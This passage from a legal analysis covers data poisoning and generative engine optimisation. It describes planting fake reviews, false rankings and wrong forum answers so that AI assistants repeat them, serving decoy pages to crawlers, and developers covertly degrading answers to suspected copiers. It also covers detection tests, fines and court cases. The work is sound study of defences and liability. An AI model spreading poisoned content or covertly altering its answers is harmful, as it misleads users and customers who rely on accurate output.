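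The agency's best defence is that the comments aren't reviews. Under the rule, a consumer review must be published on a site that exists at least partly to collect and display such reviews. A hiking shop's product page qualifies, but the comment box under a recipe may not. If the comments aren't reviews, the FTC could try to treat them as false testimonials, which the rule also covers, or rely on its general power over deceptive practices.

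In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans submitting or commissioning fake reviews and selling services that help traders do so. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine an offender up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

Neither the FTC's rule nor the UK ban requires proof that a buyer was misled or that the review reached a model. But only public authorities can enforce the FTC's rule, and a rival can't use the UK ban to claim damages. No published action under either appears to concern reviews written for an AI assistant to find.

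### Interference and breach of contract

The developer of the coding assistant has no false statement about its product to complain of, but it might claim interference with its business. In California, it would have to show a likely sale to identifiable customers, the poster's knowledge of them, a deliberate and wrongful act that disrupted the sale, and a loss. The act must be wrongful for a legal reason other than the interference itself, as Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin (2003) confirmed. Posting a wrong answer on a forum breaks no law by itself, so the claim would probably depend on winning the computer damage argument first.

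English law is no easier for a developer whose model has been contaminated. The House of Lords held in OBG v Allan (2007) that the tort of causing loss by unlawful means requires the defendant to use unlawful means against a third party and so interfere with that party's freedom to deal with the claimant. Programmers who abandon a coding assistant because it works badly are still free to use it.

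The FTC can also act against "unfair methods of competition", a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage that fits no older legal category. That may be the best US law for such a case, but the harmed company can't sue under it and would have to persuade the FTC to bring the case.

Where a contract exists, breach of contract is by far the strongest claim. The claimant must prove an agreement, a breach and a resulting loss, but usually not a motive. A developer that catches a data supplier mislabelling 5% of its work can sue even if it never learns whether a competitor paid for it. The supplier will probably point to a clause that limits its liability to the price of the work, which could be $40,000 for labels that spoiled a model worth millions. A developer should therefore negotiate a higher limit for deliberate tampering, the right to inspect the supplier's records, and fixed compensation for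 each batch that fails an agreed test.

ByteDance's lawsuit against Keyu Tian shows why the fixed sum matters, since the company won only a small fraction of what it had claimed.

Someone who posts false answers on a forum usually breaks the forum's terms too. Normally only the forum can enforce those terms, and it may have little reason to sue for an AI company's benefit.

### Proving the case

Every private claim needs evidence of who planted the text, which is hard to get when the accounts are anonymous. In the US, many courts follow Dendrite v. Doe (2001), under which a claimant must show evidence for the basic parts of its case before a website has to identify an anonymous user. English courts can make a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires someone caught up in wrongdoing, such as a forum, to disclose the wrongdoer's identity. Either process may identify only an agency hired to plant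 the text, in which case the agency's invoices and messages would be the most valuable documents in the case.

The standard of proof is lower in civil cases than in criminal ones, but circumstantial evidence may still not meet it. In the earlier example of an insecure coding assistant, the estimated chance of sabotage was 80%. If competitors were responsible for half of such attacks, the chance that a competitor carried out this one would be 40%. A civil court normally requires more than 50%, and the plaintiff would also have to show which competitor was responsible.

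It is easier to show that the text reached the model through retrieval than through training. An assistant's operator can ask 200 questions about the kettles, block the suspect pages and ask them again. If warnings about leaks drop from 60 answers to four, the pages were almost certainly responsible. Chen and Zhu recommend repeating such tests over time and also gathering records of abnormal citations and logs of when the agency placed its articles. They warn against relying on a single answer, because a chatbot's output varies. An outside seller can ask the questions but can't block the pages, so it would need the operator's help or a court order.

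For contaminated training data, the best evidence is a comparison between models trained with and without the suspect text. The developer would also have to show its dataset to the other side's experts, which could be dangerous for a company accused of training on copyrighted books. eDiscovery Today's *Data Poisoning* predicts that training data will come under more scrutiny in litigation generally. A developer might rather absorb a loss than open its files.

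Loss often accounts for most of the award, even though it has the least evidence behind it. Suppose the competitor's kettle sales fall from 10,000 a month to 9,000 for three months, while sales at similar companies fall by 4%. Without the smear, the competitor might have sold 9,600 a month, so it lost about 1,800 sales. At $15 profit each, that is $27,000, less than many lawsuits cost. A court order to remove the comments may be worth more to the competitor than damages.

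### Suing the company whose assistant repeated the claim

A seller that can't find the poisoner may be able to sue the assistant's operator. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that a Munich court held Google directly liable in June 2026 for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than a display of other people's pages.

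Two local publishers brought the case. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that people who searched for the publishers and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam" saw a summary that wrongly linked the publishers to scams. ASIS International's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* adds that Google hadn't corrected the answers after a formal warning letter. The decision is a preliminary injunction, so it isn't final, and there is no suggestion that anybody planted the claims.

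The reasoning would help a seller whose competitor had planted poisoned pages, since the operator would be liable for the answer wherever it came from. It would also give operators a strong reason to remove such pages as soon as they get a complaint. But a company with something to hide could send warning letters about accurate criticism, and a cautious operator might suppress it.

American courts may be less helpful. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT carried a warning that its answers could be wrong, the journalist who received the accusation hadn't believed it, and the host could show no loss. A seller that loses customers because they believed an assistant's false claims would have a better case.

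### Fines and cases in China

China has gone furthest in punishing deceptive generative engine optimisation (GEO). Its revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect in October 2025. Article 9 bans false or misleading promotion, including helping another business to do it, and Article 12 bans spreading false information that damages a competitor's reputation. Article 13 bans using data, algorithms or other technical means to disrupt a competitor's online service.

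In June 2026, a district regulator in Beijing fined the GEO agency Baifu Technology 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) under Article 9 and related rules for online business. 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026) reports that inspectors found six plaques on the office wall, with titles such as China's most influential GEO brand, which the company had bought for 2,400 yuan. On its website, Baifu claimed a 49% market share and a score of 99.6. It had adapted these figures from a competitor's advertising and placed them across the web to improve its own ranking in AI answers. It promised its 27 clients a place in the top three or five but didn't check whether the articles it placed for them were true. Baifu apologised and said that no client had suffered.

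A Shenzhen agency received the same 50,000 yuan fine in October, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). It had used software to work out what chatbots tend to cite, then invented industry scores and posted them on several platforms.

IT之家 also writes that the Beijing regulator found that Baifu had disrupted AI search products. The fuller report in June doesn't mention this. The difference matters because disruption, as Chen and Zhu explain, is much harder to prove than false promotion. A regulator can punish an invented ranking without showing that any AI model cited it or any customer believed it. To prove disruption, it must show what technical means the agency used and how they affected the service. A chatbot that quotes a false article may still be working normally in the legal sense.

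Both fines were for self-promotion rather than for smearing a competitor, and both were small. An agency charging the top price listed earlier, 32,800 yuan for three months, would receive 50,000 yuan from one client in less than five months. With a one-in-ten chance of being fined that much, its expected penalty would be 5,000 yuan. Serious cases of false promotion can bring fines of up to 2 million yuan, which would deter far more agencies if regulators imposed them.

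Private claims have also succeeded. The Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a social media platform against two companies whose writing tool produced fake recommendations in the platform's style. The court held that the platform had a protected interest in its users' authentic posts and awarded it 100,000 yuan. Forums that chatbots use as sources might make the same argument against the makers of programs like Liqing.

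Smears have mostly led to police action, but against lies meant to deceive human audiences rather than AI models. In August 2026, Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* reported 14 police cases about false claims against companies, including AI-made videos of car crashes. Most of those responsible received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

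Lawyers disagree about whether China needs new law. Caixin Global cites Professor Zhao Binghao, who argues that advertising and competition laws written for traditional media leave liability for GEO abuse unsettled. Chen and Zhu think the existing laws are adequate but hard to apply, for instance when each article is true but the selection misleads. Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes judging GEO by its authenticity, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. Thousands of accurate articles published under invented names would still fail the transparency test.

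Clients, agencies and AI providers can all bear responsibility. Chen and Zhu would put most of it on a client that orders false claims or knowingly tolerates them. An agency that invents the claims, or helps a client it knows is lying, may also be liable. They would not hold an AI provider liable for everything it cites, but they don't accept that it is excused because its technology is neutral. In an article published by the World Internet Conference, the lawyer Liao Huaixue says that brands gain little by pleading ignorance of what their agencies did.

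### What Chinese authorities said after the broadcast

Datayuan's *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, a post on a Chinese technology blog, lists the official measures. The internet regulator targeted data poisoning and GEO abuse in a campaign in February 2026, before CCTV demonstrated the practice with an invented product, the Apollo-9 wristband. On 23 April, the market regulator made GEO poisoning a priority in its work on online advertising.

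In June, the market regulator also issued a guide on how advertisements may cite rankings and statistics. Han Kun Law Offices (2026), a Chinese law firm, explains that a company can't escape the ban on words such as "best" by inventing a narrow category to be first in. The category must be at least as broad as one in the national industry classification, and the ranking must cover an area at least as large as a province. These rules would cover many of the rankings that agencies write for chatbots to find, provided the regulator can show they are advertisements.

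China's Ministry of State Security treats poisoning as a security threat. It warned about polluted training data in August 2025 (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*) and again on 21 April 2026. According to Datayuan, the second warning accused hostile foreign forces of using GEO to spread rumours through AI models. Such warnings impose no duties, but Chinese companies are unlikely to ignore them.

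China Media Project objects that the state itself manipulates Chinese chatbots' answers, on a larger scale and for political ends. This is a reason not to copy a system in which the government decides which statements count as poison, though it doesn't make the fines for invented rankings unjust.

### May a website lie to a crawler?

A publisher that serves false articles only to AI crawlers would normally have no contract with the crawlers' operators. No general law in the US or UK requires people to tell the truth to strangers, and in United States v. Alvarez (2012) the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The publisher can also argue that the operator ignored its instructions to crawlers and took work that the publisher sells.

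Publishers of reference books have long planted false entries to catch copiers. In Feist v. Rural (1991), Rural, a telephone company, had put four invented listings in its directory, and all four appeared in Feist's competing directory. Rural lost because copyright doesn't protect facts, but the court didn't criticise the trap. eDiscovery Today describes the modern version, in which publishers plant unique phrases or invented facts that can serve as evidence if a model later repeats them. An invented word that nobody would look up, like Google's "hiybbprqag", can provide this evidence without misleading users.

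As with poisoning as protest, the main objection is the harm to the assistant's users. The law limits what property owners can do even to intruders. In Katko v. Briney (1971), an Iowa court upheld damages for a trespasser shot by a trap that the owners had set in an empty farmhouse. Harming a patient who asks an assistant about a medicine is harder to justify, because the patient hasn't trespassed.

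That patient might still struggle to sue. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a US court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide. But the publisher didn't know the guide was wrong. Someone who invents a drug dose and expects an assistant to repeat it has a much weaker defence, even if the intended victim was an AI company.

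The crawler may also have more right to collect the pages than the publisher thinks. The US appeals court in hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022) found that collecting public web pages probably doesn't break the computer fraud law. EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible pages for data mining unless the owner has reserved its rights, which for online material must be done in a machine-readable form. A publisher that hasn't done this would struggle to argue that the copying infringed its copyright.

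A website can probably legally serve decoys made of accurate text or harmless invented markers. But false statements about a named business could be trade libel, and false statements about health or safety could make the publisher liable for injuries. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of page when it is served only to a crawler.

### May a developer secretly alter a customer's answers?

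An AI developer does have a contract with its customers, including those it suspects of copying. If it secretly weakens its answers to the university team in the earlier exam-marking example, the team doesn't get the normal service it has paid for and relies on.

In the US, the FTC treats a practice as deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, which surely includes whether they are getting the advertised model. In the UK, consumers who pay for digital content are entitled to content that matches its description and is of satisfactory quality, and contract terms can't remove that right. A university has fewer automatic rights because it isn't a consumer, but a developer can't use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud.

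The developer would point out that its terms forbid copying and warn that answers may be wrong. It would also argue that if it may refuse to serve a copier at all, it may give that copier bad answers. This defence is persuasive against a proven copier. A copier that opened accounts under false names would also be in an awkward position to accuse the developer of dishonesty.

None of this works against an innocent customer, who broke no rule. A warning about accidental mistakes doesn't cover those the developer makes deliberately. The September 2026 advice from the NSA, CISA and FBI to alter answers to suspected copiers doesn't change the law or protect a developer that follows it. A clear notice that the developer may limit or change answers when it suspects copying would help, especially on the sign-up page, but one paragraph in a 319-page document would help much less.

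Developers have a lawful alternative to contaminating a copier's training data, which is to take the copier to court. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that breaking a service's terms doesn't normally violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that getting round a ban with false accounts or other people's credentials could. In United States v. Cuomo, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had violated the Act by entering other people's details on a public state website to extract protected records. But winning may not achieve much when the copier is abroad. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* accepts that criminal charges against people in China would be hard to enforce and recommends export restrictions and sanctions.

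No court appears to have decided whether a developer may secretly alter a suspected copier's answers. No lawsuit is known to have resulted from the leaked fake-tools setting in Claude Code.

### Duties on the developer

Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to resist poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or any pretrained component. The duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system, such as a company that sells software for screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot that recommends products, because that isn't a high-risk system.

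This duty was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, in most cases until December 2027, so providers should check the date that applies to their product.

Article 55 gives companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models a different duty, to assess serious risks and provide adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention data poisoning. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model could therefore have to guard against poisoned pretraining data it has never seen. It should ask the model's developer for test results and records of the data's sources before it buys.

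China's 2023 rules for generative AI services also require providers to take effective steps to improve the quality and accuracy of their training data. The World Internet Conference article notes that enforcement is difficult when the manipulated content comes from elsewhere. It reports that some major chatbots labelled commercial content more clearly after the March broadcast.

These laws bind the defender. A rival that poisons a recruitment tool's training data doesn't break Article 15, though the tool's provider might.

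American guidance is voluntary. NIST's classification of attacks helps developers decide what to test for, but they face no penalty for ignoring it. The NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. It identifies three main risks, according to Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025): weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, which is gradual change in the data a system encounters. The agencies recommend tracking where data came from and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes.

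Customers can make such guidance binding by writing it into their contracts. A court might also use it to judge whether a developer took reasonable care.

### Sharing warnings with competitors

Bad code planted on a forum will probably reach several developers, so a warning from the first one to find it would help the others a lot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement covers only members, which leaves out most open-model projects, and outsiders can't tell how often members use it.

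Competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them an exemption for sharing cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of customer lists and business plans. Sokhansanj notes that Congress had extended the Act only to 30 September 2026, so a company should check whether it is still in force before relying on it. It is also unclear whether a list of misleading product reviews counts as a cyber threat indicator, since posting such reviews doesn't require breaking into a computer system.

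Sharing can be lawful without the exemption. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers can reduce the antitrust risk by sharing web addresses, hashes and samples of the poisoned text, but not which customers complained or when the next model will be ready. Each developer should then decide for itself what to block. If five developers agreed to stop buying from a data supplier on one company's suspicion, the supplier could accuse them of a boycott, and of defamation if the suspicion was wrong.

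| Measure | Whom it binds | Known use against contamination |
|---|---|---|
| China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, Article 9 | Sellers and GEO agencies | Fines in Beijing and Shenzhen |
| US and UK bans on fake reviews | Businesses that write, buy or sell them | None involving AI answers |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | None |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public AI services | No known penalty for failing to resist poisoning |
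| NIST's and the security agencies' guidance | Nobody | Not enforceable |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Its member companies | No public record |

### What a rival can still do

A rival can make a developer's model worse or less popular without contaminating its training data. It may block the developer's crawlers, publish true criticism of the developer's products as often as it likes, and write pages that are easy for assistants to quote. It may also outbid the developer for a data supplier, subject to merger and competition law.

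In the US and UK, posting wrong programming answers under invented names also carries almost no legal penalty. The forum can close the accounts, but the AI developer would need to persuade a court to extend computer misuse law to text that the developer's own crawler collected. A competitor would be foolish to rely on this, because one leaked email could expose it and lead to a test case against it.

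Developers can partly close the gap with contracts. A developer that licenses a programming forum's archive can require the forum to exclude deleted and disputed answers, report clusters of suspicious accounts, and preserve those accounts' registration details for a court. The forum could also change its terms of use to let licensees sue anyone who posts false answers to damage a model. The developer would then have its own claim for breach of contract, without having to show that anyone had damaged a computer.
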